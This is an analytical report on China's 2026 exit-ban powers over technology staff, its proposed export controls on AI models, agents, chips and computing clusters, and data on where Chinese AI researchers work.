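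The ground may also be meant as a warning. Dylan Loh of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the restrictions "send a message" that China will act to prevent leaks in sensitive areas. Article 4 makes it clear to engineers that breaching export rules can lead to a travel ban, which the vague wording of Article 12(5) does not.

### An engineer about to join a foreign competitor

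Suppose an engineer at a private AI company in Shenzhen has accepted a job with a competitor in London. She is a Chinese citizen with a valid passport. Her work involves no state secrets, and no agency has told her to get approval before travelling. To stop her under the technology ground, the commerce ministry or another State Council department would have to conclude that:

- export rules control some of the technology she works with
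- she has already broken those rules, for example by passing the technology on without a licence
- her breach may endanger industrial or technological security.

Her new job does not meet the second condition, because an export under the technology import and export regulations requires a transfer. She transfers nothing by accepting a job offer or flying abroad with what she knows.

The Export Control Law is broader, but it covers only controlled items, such as military goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, along with related technical data. It applies when a Chinese citizen supplies such an item to a foreign organisation or individual. If the engineer worked on such technology, she could break the law by handing a document about it to the London company's recruiter in Shenzhen.

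Her conduct so far therefore matters more than her destination. If she has taken no files and revealed nothing controlled in her interviews, there is no violation. A fear that she will reveal something in London is not enough under Article 4. If she has uploaded the code of a restricted system to her new employer's server without a licence, that is a violation, and the ministry only needs to add that it may endanger technological security.

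Many real cases would be less clear. She might have explained a restricted method during a video interview, or saved work documents in a cloud account with servers abroad. Song and Guan ask companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices and spoken communication could amount to a transfer. They say cases where employees join overseas competitors need particular attention. They advise key technical staff to check beforehand whether their work is controlled and to keep a record of the check. Whether an AI engineer's work is controlled may depend on the export controls that China proposed in October.

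The company she is leaving cannot impose an exit ban. Breaking a promise not to work for a competitor, or taking a trade secret that no export rule covers, does not by itself meet the conditions of the technology ground. The company could sue her, and a court could forbid her to leave China until the case was settled, under a separate ground in the exit and entry law.

Officials have other ways to stop her. They could use Article 12(5), which allows them to act on what she might do in London. They could also question her about the purpose of her trip. If she said she was going on holiday, immigration officials could refuse her exit under Article 3 for the false statement alone. Telling the truth would avoid that risk but alert them to her new job.

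No one would have to prove the case against her in court before she reached the airport. Article 4 sets no standard of evidence, and if the ministry decided that notifying her could affect national security, she might never learn what it thought she had done.

If she left China, gave controlled technology to the London company and later visited her parents in Shenzhen, officials could also bar her from leaving a second time.

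### The official explanation and its critics

Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists the regulation's aims as standardising border management, protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development. The government gives more specific reasons in a question-and-answer document republished by the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026). It says that as more people travelled, some were tricked into going abroad or left under false pretences to work in illegal gambling and telephone fraud, while others illegally transferred technology after leaving China.

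The technology ground only partly addresses this last problem. An exit ban cannot stop someone who is already abroad, and Article 4 does not let officials ban a person who has not yet broken a rule. Officials can use the ground against people who transfer technology before leaving, or who transfer it while abroad and then come home. To prevent a first offence abroad, they would need Article 12(5) or controls such as the reported travel approvals.

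In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, tried to reassure the public, saying the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities and not at ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News. The state newspaper Global Times accused foreign media of focusing on phrases about restricting departures and said the rules refined existing ones.

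Some people in Beijing were not reassured. One resident told The Globe and Mail that colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before 15 September. The newspaper found that the combination of national security, trade and ordinary travel warnings caused the most alarm. Article 2 requires immigration officials to dissuade people, when necessary, from visiting the most dangerous countries, but The Star notes that a risk warning does not automatically lead to an exit ban.

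Critics mainly object to the discretion the regulation gives officials. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's government body for China policy, said the rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis, according to Reuters. Shen was particularly concerned about the new language on export controls. Beijing regards people from Taiwan as Chinese citizens, so Taiwanese engineers visiting the mainland could face the same bans.

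Shen's claim that there was no earlier legal basis is overstated for bans on national security grounds, since Article 12(5) had already been in force for 13 years. The objection to discretion is stronger. The requirement of a violation is less firm than it sounds, because the department that wants to stop the person can also decide whether the violation took place.

Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, is more worried about the ground covering activities abroad. HRIC (2026) argues that attending a rally, giving an interview or donating to an organisation could count as endangering national security, depending on what an embassy reports. The process involves no charges, defence or court verdict, and people may learn that they cannot leave only after they return to China. Article 6 may allow some of them to contest the decision afterwards, because officials must normally explain the remedies.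 However, officials could readily use the national security exception to withhold that explanation in a case about political activity. An AI researcher who criticises the government while working abroad could therefore face an exit ban unrelated to technology.

### Known use since September

No case of officials using the technology ground has become public. Hamamoto looked for cases and for detailed rules from the commerce ministry, but had found neither by 6 November 2026, seven weeks after the regulation took effect. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported on 14 September that companies were wary because they did not know how officials would apply the regulation. Officials imposed the restrictions on the Manus founders in March, before the regulation took effect, so those restrictions did not use the new ground.

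This silence is weak evidence that officials are not using the power, because China does not publish its exit bans and people who receive one may have good reasons not to talk to reporters. The best-known figures, from the Spain-based human rights group Safeguard Defenders, do not help much either. The group found about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025 and a tenfold rise in such restrictions over five years, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*. But the commerce ministry can impose a technology ban without going to court, so a count of verdicts would not include it.

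## The export controls proposed for 23 AI technologies

Whether someone can face a travel ban for breaking export rules depends on which technologies those rules control, and until October 2026 China's technology export catalogue barely covered modern AI. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026): 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The list is a draft, but since that day companies have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies before making them.

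### What the draft lists

The announcement groups the AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 listed technologies and restrict the other 26, which could be exported only with a licence, according to a question-and-answer document from China's Ministry of Commerce. At least three of the prohibited technologies are in biomedicine and solar power, so at most 11 of the 23 AI technologies would be prohibited and at least 12 would be restricted.

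Two of the AI entries concern cybersecurity. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. Rong Zhihui's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, describes the main thresholds for the other entries:

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
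|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that reach any one of three limits: 10²⁶ floating-point operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten |
| Agents | High-performance agents made wholly or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that pass one of three tests of planning, teamwork or tool use, or a combined test of real-time decision-making |
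| Chip design | None reported | Advanced designs for processors, flash memory and memory chips, for example at 14 nanometres or below |
| Computing clusters | None reported | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips, including how to connect them and keep training running when some fail |

"Core data" is the most sensitive class under China's Data Security Law, and "important data" is the class below it. The restriction on models trained on important data applies whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). A small specialised model could therefore need a licence. A developer that collected its training text from many sources may find it hard to show that none of it was important data.

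The limits on computation and parameters cover different models. Engineers commonly estimate training computation as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model of the same size used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the computation limit. It would still be restricted if officials count all its parameters.

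Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the world's top ten, which would be enough for the proposed controls to cover it. That third limit is the least predictable, because a model can enter or leave the top ten when a competitor releases a new model. Rong does not say which ranking officials would use.

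The tests for agents are more detailed. An agent's technology would be restricted if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- It splits a job into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy, and completes at least 90% of the steps.
- It coordinates at least 60 agents at once, takes no more than twice as long as a single agent and reaches 85% consistency.
- It can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time and succeeds as often when combining three or more.

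The planning test is less demanding than it looks. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time will finish a 20-step job only about 12% of the time if one failure ruins the job. Rong expects the test to affect office-work agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

The combined test targets military uses. It covers systems that plan 20 steps ahead or run ten agents at once, and that also control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beat 90% of humans in standard games. Some commercial game-playing systems already play far better than the test requires. Rong believes Tencent and NetEase could keep selling their games abroad but would need permission to transfer the decision-making technology behind them.

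Similarly, a company could export finished chips without a technology licence, but could not freely hand over their designs. Rong considers the thresholds for chip design fairly low and expects the controls to cover Huawei's chip business, the AI chip designer Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT. For clusters, a Chinese company would need a licence to export the complete plans for a 10,000-chip computing centre to the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to transfer the source code that manages one.

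### Using a model from abroad and moving it abroad

The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreigners can use a restricted model without receiving the technology behind it, so Chinese companies can still serve customers abroad in most of the ways they do now.

| What happens | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use a restricted model through a programming interface, website, app or online software service | Not an export of the model's technology |
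| A lightweight version runs locally on a user's device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Someone shares AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| A developer releases restricted AI technology as open source | Export with a simplified, "automatic" licence |
| A company deploys a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
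| A company deploys a restricted model locally abroad in a riskier setting | Export that needs an ordinary licence |

Whether a company exports controlled technology when it serves foreign customers depends on where its servers are. If a company in Hangzhou uses servers in China to answer questions from customers in Brazil, it exports no controlled technology. If it copies its model to a data centre in Singapore to answer them faster, the copying is an export, even though the customers see the same website.

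The ministry also offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips manufactured there, do joint research using foreign resources or take part in setting international standards. It says these exporters could basically proceed as soon as they report. It promises extra help for technology shared among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

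Open-source models appear in the table twice because the rules change once a model is released. The first release of a restricted model is an export and needs a licence, even if only an automatic one. After that, the controls no longer apply to what the developer has published. Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would face no real restriction, while ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would. But if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and not its training method, the method would still be controlled.

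These rules are milder than some that officials had considered. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft regulates transfers of the technology itself and does not restrict ordinary access.

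### Registration while the list is a draft

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. As of early December 2026 the ministries are not known to have adopted a final list, and the announcement sets no date for one. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, an exporter must register on the commerce ministry's website before it:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent
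- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- lets a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of technology in China.

The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must also register transfers they had begun but not finished by 16 October. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report who is sending and receiving it, the destination, the purpose and the expected value.

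The third case could cover a sale like that of Manus. If an American company bought a start-up that still owned listed technology in China, the seller would have to register before transferring the technology, so officials would know about the deal before it closed. But if the founders had moved the technology to Singapore years earlier, it might no longer count as technology in China.

Registration under the announcement involves providing information, and the announcement does not describe a decision to approve or refuse an export. Yet Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI developer, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like an approval. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad,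 state media says*, so it is unclear whether officials had examined their applications or only recorded them.

### A researcher with a published paper and an unpublished method

The catalogue affects when other rules apply to people, although it does not mention travel. Article 13 of the outbound investment regulation bars investors from moving controlled technology abroad through their staff, and the exit-and-entry regulation allows exit bans for people who break technology export rules. If the ministries adopt the draft, both regulations will cover more AI staff without being amended.

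Suppose China adopts the proposed controls unchanged. A researcher in Hangzhou has helped train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. She has found a way to stop long training runs from failing, and her company has never published the method. Suppose also that officials regard it as part of the model's core technology.

The company moves her to its Singapore office, where she spends a week explaining the method to local engineers. The company has transferred restricted technology out of China, even though she carries no files, and it needed a licence first. It might have qualified for an automatic one if the work counted as joint research using foreign resources. Without a licence, the company has broken the export rules, and probably Article 13 too if the office is a Chinese investment. She might also face an exit ban on her next visit home if a government department decided that her part in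 the transfer met the conditions.

Now suppose she flies to Singapore to present a paper her company published last year. The audience may include the same engineers, but nobody needs a licence because the technology in the paper is already public and therefore outside the controls. If someone then asks about settings the paper left out, her answer may reveal restricted technology, because the exclusion covers only what is already public.

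The ministry excludes technology that papers have already made public and offers automatic licences for open-source releases. It does not address researchers who first reveal a restricted method by submitting a paper to a foreign journal. On a strict reading, the submission is an export and needs a licence. However, the ministry's list of cases for automatic licences is open-ended, so officials could include academic publication without changing the policy.

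She could also move to Singapore without a licence and work on something else. But if she were one of the specialists who reportedly need travel approval, she would need it even to present the published paper abroad.

While the list remains a draft, her company needs no licence to share the method unless an older catalogue entry covers it. The company may still have to register, because letting the Singapore office use the method looks like licensing technology for use abroad. The announcement sets no penalty for failing to register, but officials could argue that someone who deliberately avoided registering had broken a technology export rule, which is one of the conditions for an exit ban.

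### The catalogue's earlier AI entries

China added AI to the catalogue in August 2020, two weeks after President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The additions included personalised recommendation technology, the kind that chooses which videos TikTok shows, so ByteDance could no longer expect to sell that algorithm to an American buyer without Beijing's consent.

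The older entries mostly describe what a system does, while the draft defines many of its technologies by scale and performance. A general-purpose model could fall under the controls because of how much computation it used, even if nobody built it for a sensitive task. The draft also has entries written for agents, so lawyers would no longer have to compare Manus with a video recommendation system. They would need to know how many steps it could plan and how many tools it could use.

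Rong sees the Manus affair as an important reason for the change. In Rong's account, the investment regulation controls what companies do with their people and shares, while the catalogue identifies the technology they must not take with them. China's Ministry of Commerce says that the revision is routine, noting that it has changed the catalogue several times since 2001, and that it is not aimed at any country. Both accounts can be true, since a routine revision can still respond to a recent case.

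### The ministry's reasons and the reaction

The ministry's main argument for the AI controls is that hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. It also says the controls help keep AI under human control. According to AsiaOne, Beijing was already worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks because of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

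This reason explains the two cybersecurity entries well, but it is less convincing for chip designs, the management of large clusters or agents that can use 200 tools, which are valuable to competitors whether or not anyone misuses them. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave a more commercial reason, which is that China used to rely on imported technology but now also exports it, and must keep its core technologies from leaving the country.

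The ministry also says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that precise limits make clear to companies what they can export. DIGITIMES likewise expects more clearly defined restrictions for Chinese AI companies expanding overseas in *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The figures for parameters and chip production give companies something definite to check, but the top-ten limit and the rules on training data do not.

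No major Chinese developer is known to have objected in public. The ministry says it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, so they may have objected privately. The draft would also still let them sell access to their models abroad, which is probably the business that mattered most to them.

Outside analysts were more critical, mainly of the draft's breadth and timing. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes several of them. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics noted that the registration duty applied immediately, even to exports already under way, but added that export controls are usually not bans. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, warned that registration covers investments, patent deals and company sales as well as ordinary technology transfers.

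China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the proposals could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies. A foreign company that only uses a Chinese model online should notice little change, but one that wants to run a closed model on its own servers may have to wait while the developer applies for a licence.

Wendy Cutler, an American trade policy expert, saw the draft as evidence that the trade truce between China and the United States was fragile, and said Washington might retaliate. The two governments had recently agreed to cut tariffs on US$30 billion of goods and to begin talks on AI.

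## What the controls have done so far, and whether they can work

By early December 2026, the travel approvals had been publicly known for six months, the outbound investment regulation had been in force for five, and the exit-and-entry regulation for less than three. Hardly anyone has measured their effects. The known effects concern a handful of companies, and most of what analysts have written about the effects on investors and researchers is prediction.

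### Effects on record since May

| Possible effect | Public evidence since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start-ups change where they register or raise money | Manus, which raised its latest round largely from Chinese investors and is hiring in Beijing again |
| Foreign investors withdraw or restructure | Meta, which China ordered out of Manus; no figures for other investors |
| Researchers miss conferences or emigrate early | No named case and no count |
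| Companies change postings or training abroad | Advice from law firms; no company has described a change |

The orders and warnings that officials reportedly gave MiroMind, Moonshot and StepFun may also have kept those companies in China, but it is unclear how close Moonshot or StepFun was to leaving.

The controls' effect on foreign investment is hard to isolate. According to Lim and Loo, Bloomberg reported in April that officials had told promising AI companies to reject American capital in future funding rounds unless the government approved it. American rules already barred some of the same investments. If American funds now disappear from Chinese funding rounds, the reason could be the outbound investment regulation, the officials' instruction or the American rules.

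Lim and Loo interviewed founders and advisers just before the regulation took effect, so the answers are mostly expectations. Ellen Cheng, an entrepreneur in Singapore who works with AI founders from China, found them largely unfazed, because they already knew that Chinese law on staff and data would still apply to them abroad. Liu Tingting of the law firm Stephenson Harwood expected investment in sensitive sectors to slow for a while. She also expected AI companies to ask for approval whenever they were unsure about the rules. Celia Yin of the advisory firm RMA Group said companies were waiting to see how officials would apply the rules, and that they usually spend at least a year studying a foreign market before entering it. If so, December 2026 is too early to see much change in where they expand.

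No researcher is publicly known to have missed a conference because officials refused a request to travel, but the controls' effects would be hard to spot. A Chinese researcher who misses an American conference may have failed to get an American visa, and someone who emigrates early in their career to avoid needing permission later has no reason to announce it.

In July, Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. Observers took this as a sign of a more cautious approach to diplomacy over technology, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The refusal may not have been an effect of the controls, because the delegation had come to China and nobody needed approval to travel. The visit also came while the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using models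 made by the American developer Anthropic, which gave Chinese companies another reason to decline.

Chinese AI and chip firms are meanwhile trying to keep their engineers by giving them shares (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). They would have reason to do this even without government controls, because their domestic competitors want the same people.

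### The case for holding experts back

Export controls work on things that officials can list, such as source code and chip designs. Much of a researcher's value lies in knowledge that is harder to list, such as which ideas deserve an expensive training run and how to rescue a run that is going wrong. Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, calls this knowledge "the tacit layer" in CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026). Li regrets that it is ceasing to move between countries, but a government that wants to keep it at home would consider that a success.

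Travel approvals therefore cover a risk that the technology rules miss, that of an engineer who emigrates with nothing but knowledge.

Foreign employers can also offer a great deal of money. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of US$100 million. People from China made up half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence lab, according to a leaked list mentioned in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The article summarises an essay by Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China. It is unclear how many of these people Meta hired directly from Chinese companies and how many already lived in the United States.

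The loss would be greater if a whole team left. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 31 of 223 contributors had worked on all five of DeepSeek's main papers. Their June 2026 update, published through the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, covered seven papers and 356 authors, 31 of whom had worked on all seven. A competitor that hired that group would gain people who had contributed to DeepSeek's research from its first language model to its latest.

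In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, written for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Oxford doctoral researcher Alexander Yen accepts that Beijing's restrictions may help it keep key people from leaving. But he urges Western governments not to copy them.

One reply to this case is that knowledge can reach foreigners without anyone leaving. Kaiming He was working in Beijing for Microsoft Research Asia when he and his colleagues developed residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. According to the journal Nature, their paper is the most cited research of this century. A travel restriction would not have kept the work from Microsoft, which employed them, though it might have stopped him from moving to the United States, where he now has posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind. Today, an engineer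 could also explain a method to a foreign colleague on a video call, which would fall under the export rules, not travel approvals.

The other reply is that a country keeps much of the benefit when a scientist leaves. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) tracks which countries' patents cite the research of scientists with American doctorates. Before the scientists emigrate, American patents account for 70% of the citations. Afterwards the American share falls to 50%, which is still five times the destination country's share.

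This reply applies less well to China's AI companies than to American universities. The citations are to published science, which anyone can read, but the Chinese government presumably worries most about companies' secret methods. The United States also has an unusually large number of inventors ready to use what its former students discover. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that one country loses whatever the other gains.

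### What the controls could cost

Talented people may leave before the controls apply to them. Bloomberg warned in its September report, according to InternetUA, that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers. A 22-year-old student can still leave freely, but may need permission ten years later after helping to train a leading model.

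Leaving early also has a drawback, because China now offers more of the work that such people want. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (CNA, July 2026), by a Financial Times writer, argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Nobody has yet shown which consideration has mattered more to graduates since May.

Chinese researchers who already live abroad may decide not to go back. Yen warns them that returning can mean losing the freedom to leave. The warning is reasonable, because a returnee who does well becomes the kind of person officials list. Yen also recalls Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, scientists who returned after 1949 and faced persecution in the Cultural Revolution. That comparison is a stretch, since needing permission to travel is far less severe than what they went through.

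China could lose a lot even if travel controls deter only a few researchers from returning. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found only ten returnees among 100 leading researchers. Two of the ten started companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. If travel controls had deterred him alone, China might have lost one of its best model developers.

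Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China. The article appeared eight days after Bloomberg first reported on the approvals, so these researchers had decided to return before they could have read about the approvals.

The controls may also make it harder to attract foreigners, whom the Chinese government is trying to recruit with a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The reported approval requirements apply to Chinese specialists, but a foreign scientist considering a move to Beijing may worry that they will later be extended to foreigners. Few foreign researchers have come so far. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for each one who had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

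Foreign capital could become scarcer because investors need a way to sell their shares later. A fund that expects a sale to be delayed or forbidden will pay less for its shares or invest elsewhere. Lim and Loo write that the Manus order convinced many investors that a start-up could no longer move to Singapore and then sell itself to a large Silicon Valley company. Henry Wang, a business consultant in Singapore, told them the regulation would certainly make investment less efficient, because officials want to know where money goes even after it has left China.

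Helen Wong of the investment firm ACV Capital is among those who see an advantage in clearer rules. The filing requirements are clearer, but the security review in the same regulation has no published criteria or time limits. A better reply is that Chinese investors can replace foreign ones, as they did at Manus. But Manus was already famous and had a fast-growing business, so its success in raising money is weak evidence that an unknown start-up could do the same.

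Research exchange would suffer if leading scientists travelled less. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues that American research owes its lead to openness, its ability to attract people from everywhere and put them to good use. Simon is criticising American restrictions, but the argument applies equally to Chinese ones. Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder. The reported approval requirements don't fit that pattern, since they apply to the elite but not to most students.

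The scholar Marina Zhang says in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that the share of papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers had already been falling for years. Her comments were published a month before the first report on the approvals, so a further fall after May would not by itself prove that the controls caused it.

Damien Ma opposes relying on restrictions. He told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talented people, as quoted by Nusca. Ma's own research is the best available evidence on that point.

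### What researchers' careers show

NeurIPS 2025, one of the leading AI research conferences, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of these authors, from first degree to current employer, using the histories that researchers enter on the website where they submit papers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* presents the results, which Stan describes in detail.

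Sheehan and Zhuang give comparable figures for 2019, from a sample of 675 authors. Together with figures for 2022 from Stan and 凤凰网, they show how quickly China began to keep its graduates:

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 57% | 69% |

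The samples differ, so small changes mean little. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share at 42% and the Chinese share at 28%. But the trend is far too large to be explained by differences in method. The Economist's separate analysis of the same conference, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, also found that nearly 70% of researchers with first degrees from China had stayed there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019.

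The last row of the table, the most useful for judging the controls, shows that the share of Chinese graduates working in China rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by another 12 by 2025. The first reports of officials restricting AI specialists at private companies came in early 2025, so the controls cannot explain most of the rise. Ma and Yang point instead to jobs in China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. On this evidence, China had largely solved the problem of keeping its researchers before it began to restrict their travel.

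Supporters of the controls can answer that averages matter little here, because the government reportedly restricts selected individuals. Of the Chinese-educated authors, 31% still worked abroad, which is about 18% of the whole sample, or some 1,800 people. The controls might also discourage these same people from returning. Only about 2% of the sample worked in China without a first degree from there, so China depends almost entirely on its own graduates, whether they stayed or came back.

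The figures are also limited because Ma and Yang could trace only about 40% of the authors, and those who fill in a complete career history may not be typical. Conference authors are an imperfect stand-in for people on a government list, because founders who no longer write papers and engineers whose companies keep their methods secret would not appear in the data.

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who were then working or studying at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. All 87 had stayed through the pandemic, visa delays and a series of American prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed.

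This suggests that few researchers return once they settle in the United States, which gives Beijing a reason to stop people before they leave. But if the controls push more graduates to leave at 22, most of them may never return. The study cannot show which effect is larger, because all 100 people were already abroad and none had faced the 2026 controls. The sample is also small. If it is treated as random, the true share of returnees could plausibly be anywhere between about 5% and 17%.

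The Hoover studies seem to contradict this result. For their 2025 paper, Zegart and Johnston took the authors' institutional histories from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had belonged only to Chinese institutions and 49 had belonged to an American one. Most of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States. In the 2026 update, 145 of 271 authors had worked and studied only in China, and 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned.

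The two sets of results differ because the researchers began with different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in the United States, where those who stayed are easy to find. Zegart and Johnston began with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, which Chinese scientists who settle in California seldom do. Zegart and Johnston's figure of 70.3% therefore describes DeepSeek's staff and collaborators, not the likelihood that an emigrant will return to China.

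Some of the OpenAlex records are also doubtful. In 2025 they listed DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, among other American employers. People building a language model are unlikely to work at either, so the catalogue may have mixed up researchers with the same name. Such errors would exaggerate how much the authors had moved.

Even so, the studies support the conclusion that a Chinese company can build a leading model with a team in which more than half the members have never worked or studied abroad. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates this by describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", since about a quarter of the authors in 2025 had some American affiliation. But those with foreign experience were among the most accomplished. In the update, the 80 authors with an American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, against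 a median of 681 for the whole group. The real gap is smaller than it looks, because a few very highly cited people raise an average more than a median. If foreign experience helped to make these authors so productive, a policy that discouraged going abroad and coming back would weaken the companies it is meant to protect.

All of these data describe careers before May 2026, so they cannot show whether officials have since stopped the few departures that worried them most. They do show that China kept a growing share of its researchers without the new controls, and they provide a baseline for later studies. The controls are more likely to stop those few departures than to keep talent in general, because a government can delay a few hundred people it has identified, but keeping thousands of others depends on persuading them to stay.

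### How unusual the controls are

The United States also restricts investment and technology on national security grounds. For example, its outbound investment rules prohibit American investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These rules are narrower than China's regulation, which covers every industry, and are more specific about what is forbidden.

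American law comes closest to controlling people through the "deemed export" rule, under which a company in California may need a licence to show controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff. The rule exempts published information and most basic research at universities. The engineer can lose a project or a job because of the rule, but is still free to leave the country.

Under another American rule, in force since October 2022, Americans need a licence to help develop or make certain advanced chips in China, even if they work for a Chinese company. An American engineer can fly to Shanghai without a licence but may break the law by working at a chip plant there without one. The rule regulates what the engineer does with their knowledge, much as China's technology export rules do.

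Yen notes that Western governments commonly monitor the movements of people with security clearances, but that private AI researchers, even those working close to the frontier, are ordinarily free to take better jobs elsewhere. China's reported approvals, by contrast, cover such researchers.

Taiwan offers a closer parallel. In 2022 it amended its law on relations with mainland China to cover people who work on "national core key technologies". If the government funds their work above a set level, they need approval from a review committee before travelling to the mainland, even for three years after they leave the job. Anyone who goes without approval can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (the maximum is roughly US$300,000). Taiwan publishes its list of core technologies, which includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres or below.

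| | Taiwan | China, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | People doing government-funded work on listed technologies | Individuals whom agencies consider important |
| For which trips | To mainland China | Any trip abroad |
| After leaving the job | Three years | Unknown |
| Families | Not covered | Some spouses and children |
| Published rule and penalty | Yes | No |

A democracy may also require technology specialists to get permission to travel when it fears a particular rival, as Taiwan does, but China's version is still unusual. Taiwan's law does not require an engineer to get approval to visit Tokyo or San Francisco, and the engineer can look up whether a technology is on the list and who funds the work. A listed engineer in Hangzhou reportedly needs permission to visit either city, and has no published rule to consult.
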